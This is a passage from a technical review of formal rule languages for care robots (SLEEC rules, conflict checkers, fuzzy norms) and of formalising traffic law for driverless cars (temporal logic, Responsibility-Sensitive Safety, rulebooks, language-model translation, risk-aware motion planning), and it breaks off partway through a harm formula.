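A rule has the form "when this event happens, then respond within this time, unless this condition holds". The exceptions are called defeaters, and each may have its own response. If several apply, the last one in the rule takes precedence.

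Townsend and colleagues developed their method on a robot that helps people dress, and one of the robot's rules gained exceptions as people reviewed it. The first version has the robot open the curtains when the user asks. After someone raises a privacy concern, the team adds "unless the user is undressed", in which case the robot refuses and explains why. Someone else objects that a refusal could make a distressed person worse, so the team adds "unless the user is highly distressed", in which case the robot opens the curtains. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers keep examining the rule until nobody has a further concern.

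### The smoke alarm and the fall

The home robot has a rule about smoke:

*when* SmokeDetectorAlarm *then* CallEmergencySupport *within* 2 minutes

It also has a rule about falls. If the robot finds a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes. The language requires a time limit on the ban. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, explain that an open-ended ban would permanently disable the capability.

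Suppose the user falls and refuses a call, and a pan on the stove then sets off the alarm.

- 0:00. The user falls and says no. The fall rule bans calls until 4:00.
- 1:00. The smoke alarm sounds. The smoke rule requires a call by 3:00.
- 3:00. The deadline passes while the ban is still in force.

Whatever the robot does between 1:00 and 3:00, it breaks a rule. More generally, let the alarm sound at minute *s* with a call due *D* minutes later, and let the fall happen at minute *f* with a ban lasting *B* minutes. If both rules are in force and the robot has not yet called, it has no permitted moment left when

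*s* + *D* ≤ *f* + *B*,

which means that the deadline comes no later than the end of the ban. With *D* = 2 and *B* = 4, an alarm in the first two minutes after the fall causes a conflict. An alarm three minutes after the fall does not, because the robot can wait until the ban ends at 4:00 and call before 5:00. (Calinescu and colleagues put the danger period at three minutes, which does not follow from the four-minute ban in their table of rules.)

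They repair this by shortening the ban to one minute. This works whenever the alarm follows the fall, since the robot then has at least a minute to call after the ban ends. It does not always work when the alarm comes first. The table covers cases where the user refuses a call and the robot has not called before the fall.

| Alarm | Fall | Call due by | With the 4-minute ban | With the 1-minute ban |
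|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | 0:00 | 3:00 | Conflict | Robot can call from 1:00 |
| 3:00 | 0:00 | 5:00 | Robot can call from 4:00 | Robot can call from 3:00 |
| 0:00 | 0:30 | 2:00 | Conflict | Robot can call from 1:30 |
| 0:00 | 1:30 | 2:00 | Conflict | Conflict |

In the last row, the robot has used 90 seconds of its two minutes when the user falls and refuses. The new ban runs until 2:30, half a minute past the deadline.

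A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds would never get into this position, but the smoke rule allows two minutes, and the robot may need some of that time to finish another task or get a connection. Getir Yaman and colleagues define two rules as conflicting if some sequence of events that both rules permit can lead to a dead end. By that definition, the repaired rules still conflict whenever the fall comes between one and two minutes after an unanswered alarm.

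Shortening the ban further would shrink this period but not eliminate it. A better repair would keep the one-minute ban but make an exception if the robot still has to call about smoke when the person falls. Calinescu and colleagues let a smoke alarm override the ban in their description of how the robot would run, but they did not write this priority into the revised rule, so a checker cannot take it into account.

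The published repair also cuts the ban from four minutes to one after every fall, with or without a fire, and no checker would report this as a problem. After the first minute, the rule no longer stops the robot from calling against the user's wishes. If the stakeholders thought four minutes was the right time to respect a refusal, they have lost three of those minutes in every fall to handle a rare coincidence.

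### A person who cannot answer

Even when there is no fire, the original fall rule also fails unconscious people, who most need help. They cannot assent, so the rule bars the robot from calling for help for four minutes, and nothing requires it to call after that.

Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by applying the ban only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot now needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, so the team must revisit the list of capabilities. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot ask "Are you okay?" and use machine perception to look for a response.

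This is a clear improvement, but it could still fail somebody who has had a stroke and can look at the robot but not speak. The robot might classify that person as responsive and not assenting, wait a minute, and then have no duty to call, because "does not assent" covers both refusal and silence. If the rule banned calls only when the person says no, silence would lead to a call, and the robot would not have to judge responsiveness. The robot would sometimes miss a quiet "no" and call for help that nobody wanted, but that is usually the less serious mistake.

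### Two ways to check a ruleset

Calinescu and colleagues recommend two tools that work quite differently. SLEEC-TK compares rules in pairs. It turns each rule into a process that describes every sequence of events and clock ticks the rule allows. It then runs two processes side by side, so that any event they share must happen in both at once. A model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence, searches for a point where no further event can happen.

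Getir Yaman and colleagues demonstrate the method on a firefighting drone. One rule requires a drone with a critically low battery to return home within a minute if the air is cooler than 25 °C. Another requires it to stay away from home for five minutes after sounding its alarm, because the noise would bother the people there. The checker found a sequence in which the battery becomes critical, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and after another 47 seconds the drone must be home but is still forbidden to go there. The duty begins before the ban, as it does when the smoke alarm comes before the fall.

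LEGOS-SLEEC examines the whole ruleset at once. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate every rule into a logical formula about events and times. The smoke rule becomes "for every alarm at time *t*, there is a call at some time from *t* to *t* + 2". A solver then searches for a history of events that makes all the formulas true, and the team can detect different faults by adding different statements:

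- The team adds something the robot must be able to do, such as calling for an unconscious person. If no history fits, the rules are too restrictive.
- The team adds a harm that worries somebody. If a history fits, the rules are insufficient, because the robot could obey them all and still cause the harm.
- The team removes one rule and adds a breach of it. If no history fits, the other rules already enforce it, and it is redundant.

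Finding conflicts between rules requires a more complicated search for a history in which the robot has not yet broken any rule but can no longer avoid breaking one.

Checking all the rules together can reveal redundancies that checking them in pairs would miss. Suppose one rule requires the dressing robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. A second requires it to signal as soon as it gets the request that it will open them, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of that signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone.

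SLEEC-TK checks rules in pairs. The experts who worked with Getir Yaman and colleagues found it easier to deal with two rules at a time than with problems spread across a long list. The tool can also check a robot's design against the rules. LEGOS-SLEEC searches only for conflicts in which one rule blocks a response that another requires, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some conflicts arise in other ways.

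### What the checks found

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including the home robot, a hospital triage system, a drone that looks for tree disease and a car that gives way to emergency vehicles. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for these systems. The tool took about 20 to 50 seconds per system on a laptop.

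The tool found 68 genuine problems according to the paper's breakdown, although the abstract gives the total as 62. There were 20 conflicts, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases in which the rules blocked a main function, and 38 in which they permitted a listed harm. The tool also flagged six concerns that the stakeholders dismissed. Some of these decisions took real debate, for example over whether it is bad to let patients disconnect their health sensors.

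The stakeholders had already reviewed the rules by hand and missed the 20 conflicts. Each conflict arose only when two or three of the system's 20 to 33 relevant measures had particular values, and people are bad at spotting such combinations in a list of rules.

More than half of the problems, however, were gaps in the rules. Stakeholders added a rule in 60% of the changes they made. The team behind the emergency-vehicle car began with 19 rules and added 20. Checking only for contradictions would have missed most of these gaps.

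Getir Yaman and colleagues had five experts write rules for the firefighting drone and a dressing robot, and added some of their own to test the language.

| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after repair | 9 | 16 |

The experts accepted every reported problem as genuine, but the counts overstate how often they disagreed about ethics. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because experts wrote the same rule using different names for the same capability. Many of the drone's redundancies arose because it had so few capabilities that several people wrote similar rules.

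The pairwise checks were much slower. Checking the dressing robot's rules for conflicts and redundancies took up to 38 minutes on a large server. When the researchers made all the deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish in six hours. Longer deadlines add steps to the check because the checker advances one second at a time, and the measures can change at every step.

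This could be a serious limitation for some ethical rules. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only over days or weeks, while a robot senses and decides in fractions of a second. A week has 604,800 seconds. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest using a longer tick when all the deadlines allow it, but if a weekly rule is compared with a two-minute one, the week still contains 5,040 two-minute ticks. LEGOS-SLEEC should have less trouble with long deadlines because it treats times as numbers in a formula instead of stepping through every second.

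Both studies are limited by the lack of a comparison group of experts working without the tools. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the people who wrote and judged the rules were co-authors, though they did not build the tool. The stakeholders thought that using it instead of their manual review would have saved them at least ten hours.

### Checking the design

Consistent rules are useful only if the robot follows them. Engineers can draw the control software as a diagram of states and transitions in a modelling language called RoboChart. SLEEC-TK then checks whether the rules allow every sequence of events the model can produce.

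Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a home robot whose engineers accidentally made it finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produces a sequence in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to get the user's assent and call for help, for a total of five minutes when the fall rule allows four. Engineers can see what to change from a sequence like this, but not from a simple "fail" result.

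The dressing robot's rules conflicted in a more troubling way. If the robot abandons dressing, one rule gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt and bars the robot from calling support in the meantime. The engineers separately required any call after a fall to go through within one minute. The checker found that the robot cannot follow both rules if the user falls and dressing is then abandoned. A domain expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict, so the published solution relaxes it. That removes the contradiction, but a person who has fallen may wait longer for help because of a rule about dressing. Letting a fall end the two-minute wait would probably have been better.

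The researchers could check only the rules that referred to things in their models, which were two of the drone's nine remaining rules and five of the dressing robot's 16. Each robot broke one of its checked rules. The checks took 14 seconds for the drone and about 14 minutes for the dressing robot. Much of the low coverage arose because the experts had been free to imagine capabilities that the robots did not have. Even so, a report that a design "satisfies its SLEEC rules" should state how many rules the check included.

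A finished machine can still differ from its verified model. For example, its camera system may misidentify a person on the floor as a pile of clothes. Developers can therefore also enforce the rules while the machine is running, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes.

### Language models and degrees of truth

Writing and repairing rules takes a lot of expert time, which language models may reduce. Calinescu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Feng and others on using them to turn norms into requirements, and a 2025 tool by Kleijwegt and others that helps people understand and resolve the problems SLEEC-TK reports. The stakeholders in the nine-system study asked for suggested fixes. Language models also seem well suited to recognising when two experts have given the same event different names.

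Delegating the choice of repair is riskier, because the easiest way to remove a conflict is usually to weaken one of the rules, as the one-minute ban does. A checker can test whether a suggested repair is consistent, but people still have to decide whether they can accept what would be lost.

Another line of work concerns vague words. "Highly distressed" has no obvious boundary, yet a system applying a rule has to determine whether the condition holds. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1, and applies it to the curtain rule.

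The user decides how much each type of clothing counts towards being dressed and sets a threshold for the total. In one example, a top counts 0.4, a skirt or trousers 0.5 and a nightgown 0.8, and the threshold is 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so a user wearing them counts as dressed. A sock and a hat add up to only 0.23, which is below the threshold. Numbers work well here because the user chooses them and can easily see what they mean.

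Distress is harder to assess. The robot sorts the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into three levels each, which gives 81 combinations. Somebody assigns each combination a distress value of 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. The robot then averages these values, giving more weight to combinations that better fit the readings. In the worked example, the score is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

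Assadi and Inverardi justify this threshold by saying that high distress dominates in scores above 0.6. Their formula does not quite support that. If only medium and high combinations fit the readings, a score of 0.635 means

0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635,

so medium distress has more weight than high. The balance tips at 0.65, and with that threshold the curtains would stay closed. A difference of 0.05 in a number that few users would ever see decides whether the neighbours can see them undressed. Vital signs are also a doubtful proxy here, because a fever can raise a person's heart rate and temperature without any distress about curtains.

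Fuzzy logic can represent degrees better than a yes-or-no measure, but the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them shut. The method moves the ethical judgement into weights and thresholds, which need as much scrutiny as the rule.

Assadi and Inverardi also replace "unless" with "if, then, else", because logicians can read "unless" in more than one way. The experts who worked with Getir Yaman and colleagues strongly preferred "unless" because they found it easier to read in rules with several exceptions. Readability is important because the language is meant to let lawyers and carers check what engineers build, but "unless" can also mislead.

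### Consistent rules can still be wrong

For example, one of the dressing robot's rules requires it to call support within a minute of a fall, "unless not assentToSupportCalls unless emergency". Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot is meant to need the user's assent except in an emergency. But under the language's definition, an exception with no response of its own switches the whole rule off, and if several exceptions apply, the last one takes effect. The rule therefore works out as follows.

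| User assents? | Emergency? | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Call within a minute |
| No | No | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Nothing |

The emergency clause's only effect is to cancel the duty to call support for a person who has fallen, wants help and is in an emergency. The experts reviewed this rule, and the checker correctly showed that it was consistent and that the robot's design satisfied it. The experts could fix the rule by adding "then call support within a minute" after "emergency".

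LEGOS-SLEEC could catch this error if somebody listed "a person falls in an emergency and the robot does not call" as a concern. Its test for gaps depends on that list, and no test can show that the list is complete. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's view that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they consider deciding when a ruleset is sufficient an open problem. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) show how standard solvers can reason with such rules, but they still consider an ethical review of the whole system essential.

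Even a complete set of rules would govern only proxies for the values behind them. Townsend and colleagues accept that rules about privacy may not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. Their examples of dignity include using a person's preferred title and letting people make their own tea, but a robot could do both and still humiliate someone. Assent has a similar weakness. A user with cognitive impairment may have told her family last month that she always wants help after a fall, then fall and refuse help because she is confused or embarrassed. The home robot's rule depends only on what she says after the fall.

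People may also disagree about the right rule, however clearly they write it. One person may think that an adult's refusal of help should stand as long as she is conscious, while another may think that a frail person on the floor needs help even if she refuses it. Townsend and colleagues do not promise that discussion will settle such questions, and they warn that it may expose deeper disagreement. They argue that involving the people concerned still makes the outcome more legitimate, and that the team should identify any conflict it cannot resolve and adopt a policy for handling it.

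Calinescu and colleagues would go further and cancel a robot if its stakeholders cannot agree on the requirements. They consider this a positive outcome because it keeps a machine that may violate people's norms out of their homes. The principle is good, but the process gives no one the power to enforce it. A developer who has already paid for the robot has a strong incentive to weaken the disputed rule until the check passes.

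## Turning traffic law into formal requirements

Most of a driverless car's rules come from the traffic code, which legislators wrote for people, whereas a care robot's users, carers and engineers can agree on its rules among themselves. Before a computer can check whether a car obeys the code, someone has to decide exactly what each rule means.

### Why a traffic code is not a program

Imprecise terms cause much of the difficulty. German drivers must keep a safe distance, but the general rule gives no figure in metres. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues explain in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020) that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases despite a lack of evidence. Few witnesses could say whether a gap was 20 metres or 25. A driverless car records the gap, so its developers need a numerical definition of a safe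 distance.

Rules also leave out what every driver knows. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids drivers on a road with a solid white line from using the oncoming lane when overtaking. A program needs to be given three facts that people already know: such a road has at least two lanes, the line separates opposing traffic, and overtaking usually means changing lanes.

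Exceptions are often missing too. If another car cuts in, the driver behind is suddenly too close through no fault of their own, but this would be a violation under a bare distance rule. Duties can conflict, as when a parked van blocks a lane beside a solid line. The law also varies by place and date. At German traffic lights with a green-arrow sign, drivers may turn right on red after stopping. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, add that revised laws take effect on specific dates, so a car has to switch to the new version promptly.

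### A following distance in temporal logic

Maierhofer and colleagues formalized German motorway rules in four steps. They first collected the relevant statutes, treaty articles and court decisions. They then rewrote each rule as a precise sentence in ordinary language, which lawyers could check. Next, they defined the terms in that sentence so that a computer could evaluate them. Finally, they combined the terms in a formula.

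The formulas use metric temporal logic, which adds time and durations to ordinary logic. With shortened names, the rule on following distance is

G ( sameLane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] ( cutIn ∧ P(¬cutIn) ) ⇒ safeDistance ).

The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "not" and "if … then". The letters are the temporal operators:

- G means "at every moment".
- O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the last three seconds".
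- P means "at the previous moment".

A car has just begun to cut in if it is cutting in now but was not a moment ago. In English, the formula reads: "At every moment, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not begin cutting in during the last three seconds, keep a safe distance from it."

If a car cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the formula registers a breach only if the driver behind fails to restore the safe distance within three seconds. A driver who creates the small gap by changing lanes behind another car does not get those three seconds, because the car in front did not cut in.

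Another operator, F, means "at some later moment". It appears in a rule against moving into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to join from a slip road. A car in traffic has to predict whether the vehicle will join, whereas someone checking a recording can look at what happened next.

The term "safeDistance" still needs a definition. For two vehicles at the same speed *v*, the researchers' definition and settings give

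*d* = *v*²/(2 × 10) − *v*²/(2 × 10.5) + 0.3*v*.

The follower reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s², and the vehicle ahead brakes slightly harder, at 10.5 m/s². At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the following distance is 20 − 19.05 + 6, or about 7 metres. This very short gap may suit a fast-reacting machine with excellent brakes on a dry road, but a human driver would cover it in about a third of a second.

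### What recorded drivers did

Maierhofer and colleagues applied their formulas to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly filmed by drone on German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 77.92% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not overtake on the right | 99.17% |
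| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| All the rules tested | 36.56% |

More than a third of the vehicles failed a very lenient distance test within a few seconds, so a longer recording or a more cautious formula would presumably find more violations. The high score for not impeding traffic means little, because a vehicle fails only if it drives at least 15 m/s below the permitted or suggested speed. For example, a vehicle driving at 80 km/h on a motorway with no limit passes.

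At most about 2% of vehicles broke more than one rule, since the failure rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3% and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one. The overlap may be small because drivers who followed too closely were stuck behind someone and could not speed.

Junctions are harder to formalise. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and police signals, and assumes that the car has a clear view. Its stop-sign formula requires a car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. The sign only requires drivers to stop and give way, so a driver who stops for two seconds and then gives way violates the formula despite obeying the sign.

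About 90% of the vehicles recorded at two German junctions satisfied the stop-sign formula, but that includes the majority that never faced a stop sign. Of those that did, more than a fifth must have failed, typically by rolling through slowly or by stopping on or just past the line. In separate scenarios generated by a traffic simulator, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. Those vehicles behaved randomly, so the figure does not indicate how driverless cars behave.

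Neither study tested a commercial automated system. For evidence on such systems, Jian and colleagues cite only incidents, including lane and traffic-signal violations during Tesla's trial of its driving software in China, and a Baidu robotaxi that stopped inside a junction and caused long queues. They blame the fact that most driving models learn from driving data without any explicit knowledge of the law. If the data resemble the motorway recordings, a model that imitates them well will learn to follow other vehicles too closely.

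Traffic violations by human drivers also affect an autonomous car that obeys every rule. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff point out that predictions of other vehicles' movements largely assume that drivers obey the law, and fail when drivers break it. They instead trained neural networks to predict violations.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, worked from a general legal duty rather than the traffic code. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS limits what a driver must expect of others, because a driver who prepared for the worst that everyone else could possibly do would never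 set off.

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the calculation assumes that the car in front brakes suddenly and the car behind responds late.

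1. During the response time ρ, the rear car may still be accelerating at *a*. From speed *v*ᵣ, it travels *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches *v*ᵣ + *a*ρ.
2. It then brakes at *b*, and needs a further (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) to stop.
3. Meanwhile the front car, braking at *B* from speed *v*_f, stops after *v*_f²/(2*B*).

Because the front car brakes harder, the gap keeps shrinking once the rear car is the faster of the two, and it is smallest when both have stopped. The initial gap must therefore cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

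*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative.

Take two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes, by which time it is doing 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is

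21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The motorway formula gave 7 metres at the same speed. Both calculations of a "safe distance" are correct, but the RSS distance is eight times as long because the assumptions differ. If the rear car alone braked differently in the RSS example, at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap would fall to 36.3 metres. If the front car alone braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap would rise to 61.5 metres.

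A larger gap is not always better. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. In a busy city, other drivers would keep pulling into a gap of 56.5 metres.

### What the proof covers

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the minimum. The rear car must then limit its acceleration during the response time and afterwards brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof assumes that the car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes too small, this response prevents contact until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to check that RSS prevents collisions between cars travelling one behind another.

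A car that follows the RSS rules is guaranteed not to run into the car ahead, provided the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than *B*. It also never causes a crash under RSS's own definition of responsibility, and if everyone complied there would be no collisions.

Crashes can still happen when other people break the rules or the assumptions fail. On a crowded motorway, a car cannot stop the vehicles around it from hitting it. If the front car in the worked example hit a stationary lorry and stopped almost instantly, a car following 56.5 metres behind and doing only the minimum RSS requires would hit the front car at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The proof also assumes that the measured distances and speeds are correct, so sensor errors need a separate argument.

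The proof also does not establish legal innocence. Suppose a pedestrian waits at a crossing on red while a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car may continue at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close, the car "is not responsible". But if the pedestrian is a small child edging off the kerb, a court might well find that a careful driver would have slowed down. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that RSS has no legal basis, because its rules do not come from national law.

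RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts. The proof takes that line as given and shows what follows from it.

### Rulebooks and the solid line

A proof of this kind needs rules that never conflict, but many traffic rules do. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), working at the self-driving company nuTonomy, developed a method for handling such conflicts in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule is a function *r* that scores how badly a possible outcome breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for example, might count the seconds spent above the limit. A car that has to break a rule can use these scores to break it as little as possible.

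A rulebook ranks rules but may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less. No improvement on a lower-ranked rule can outweigh a breach of a higher-ranked one, as it could if violations were weighted and added up.

In an invented example, a car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic. The car should leave the cyclist 1.5 metres of space.

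| Option | Space short of 1.5 m | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 0 | 0 | 30 s |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0.8 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 |

The ranking decides what the car does:

| Ranking, highest first | Result |
|---|---|
| Space, line, delay | Waits |
| Space, delay, line | Crosses the line |
| Line, delay, space | Squeezes past |
| Delay, then space and line unranked | Passes, but the software chooses how |

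A rule against collisions stands above all of these, so an oncoming car would rule out crossing the line.

Censi and colleagues use the last ranking for an obstruction in the lane. This is sensible for a parked van, because the car might otherwise wait behind it all day, but dangerous for a cyclist, because it puts the car's progress above the cyclist's safety. The rulebook cannot determine whether a slow cyclist counts as an obstruction, so the developer has to decide.

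National law may settle the case differently. The German rule that Zin and colleagues use as their example forbids the car from crossing the solid line. Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear. In Britain, that crossing breaks no rule and should score zero. Developers who relied on ranking alone would record a violation where the law makes an exception.

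Censi and colleagues suggest starting with an international rulebook and adding regional rules. But a new rule is guaranteed to preserve the existing order only if it goes below all the others. A country that wants its cyclist-clearance law above passenger comfort may therefore have to re-examine the whole ranking. They estimated that Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups, while their own production software had about 15 rules.

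Rankings can also put avoiding blame ahead of reducing harm. In one experiment, the planner's input showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead and moving towards the car, one on the wrong side of the road. The car could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When collisions that were its own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. The second ranking might be better for the manufacturer legally, but the people in both vehicles would probably prefer the first.

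*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines ranked rules with a temporal logic that can measure how far a car is from breaking a rule.

### Translation by language models

Formalising 200 traffic rules by hand is slow. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalised rules in the literature. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposed a machine-readable code whose rules engineers could run side by side to find conflicts. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still included handling ambiguous traffic rules in a research agenda.

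Language models could do much of the translation. *TR2MTL* (2024) used them to turn German and international traffic rules into metric temporal logic. With GPT-4 reasoning step by step, it reached 72.91% accuracy, according to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

Zin and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the harder task of writing 20 rules that German courts had inferred about the solid white line in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. With 19 worked examples, the model got 12 right when the rules were in ordinary language and 11 when they were in a simplified, more regular English. It got 15 right with no examples but with instructions to identify who may do what and describe the road scene before writing the code.

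The method is promising, but it beat the alternatives by only three or four rules. It got 15 of 20 rules right, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. All the rules also concern one road marking. At a 75% success rate, a 200-rule code would contain about 50 errors. Models much stronger than GPT-4.1 are now available and would probably make fewer errors.

Even a correct translation may cover only part of the law. The Prolog version of the solid-line rule prohibits overtaking using the oncoming lane, but not overtaking within the lane. A car that checked only this rule could squeeze past a cyclist. It also needs a rule about side clearance and software that recognises that both rules apply.

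Jian and colleagues studied that second problem, using 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law and 227 categories of road situation. A small language model with no special training found 96% of the categories that applied to a provision, but only 19% of the categories it picked were correct. For instance, it matched provisions to junctions when they merely mentioned traffic lights. After ordinary fine-tuning, 87% of the model's picks were correct, but it found only 39% of the applicable categories. The researchers' method, which trains a short prompt for each category, found 95% of the applicable categories, and 76% of its picks were correct.

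For a driverless car, a missed rule is usually worse than an irrelevant one, but irrelevant rules can make the car stop or slow down for no reason. Jian and colleagues also had the model write the resulting driving requirements and scored them by how closely their wording matched human-written ones. This is a weak test of legal accuracy, because changing a speed limit from 30 km/h to 50 km/h changes only one word.

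### Whose interpretation counts

Nearly every formula contains a choice that the law left open. For example, a research group chose the three-second stop and the 0.3-second reaction time. Letting researchers make these choices does no harm in a study of recorded traffic, but it would matter in a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

The engineers who built these methods want regulation to settle some of the choices. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the braking and response-time values. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations to fix the priorities on safety and liability after public debate, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. Both groups worked for companies that would benefit from legal certainty.

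Regulators can set physical quantities, as the European Union did with braking and reaction times for when another vehicle cuts in. The main drawback is that manufacturers may treat the required minimum as the target.

Courts can still find that a car drove carelessly even though it satisfied the official formula. If that happens, the regulator should change the formula and manufacturers should update their fleets. Satisfying the formula should not protect manufacturers from such findings, because that would turn an engineering approximation into law.

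Few judges or legislators can check a temporal-logic formula, so officials could instead check and approve the plain sentence that Maierhofer and colleagues write first, along with a set of worked cases such as the cyclist and the solid line. Engineers would then have to show that their code gives the approved answers. If the sentence and the code disagreed, the sentence should prevail, because human drivers must follow the same law and cannot be expected to read the code.

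## Sharing risk among road users in motion planning

A driverless car that obeys every traffic rule can still choose between paths that expose the people nearby to different amounts of risk. If the car is between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right, moving right makes a collision with the cyclist more likely, and the cyclist would be hurt far worse than anyone in the car. Moving left puts the car's passengers in more danger from the lorry. The software must choose a position, so it divides the risk between the cyclist and the passengers whether or not its developers considered fairness. IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, makes the same point about routine decisions such as when to brake and how much distance to keep.

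The motion planner is the software that picks the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Planners usually weigh safety against travel time and comfort. A few recent ones also account for who bears the risk.

### From candidate paths to risks

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, described such a planner, and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023. TUM (2023), the university where they developed it, announced it as the first ethical algorithm to spread risk fairly instead of making either/or choices. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), adds detail and further tests. Ten times a second, the planner does the following:

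1. It generates many candidate paths for the next two seconds by varying the car's final speed and its position across the lane.
2. For each path, it estimates the chance of a collision with each road user nearby, and the harm to each party.
3. It sorts the paths. Physically impossible ones rank lowest, followed by those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones.
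4. It scores the paths in the highest category that has any, and follows the one with the lowest score.

To estimate collision probabilities, a neural network predicts where each road user will be as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely position, and the planner calculates how much of that distribution the car would overlap.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the chance of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly a crash would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, the change is

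Δ*v* = *m*_B/(*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α),

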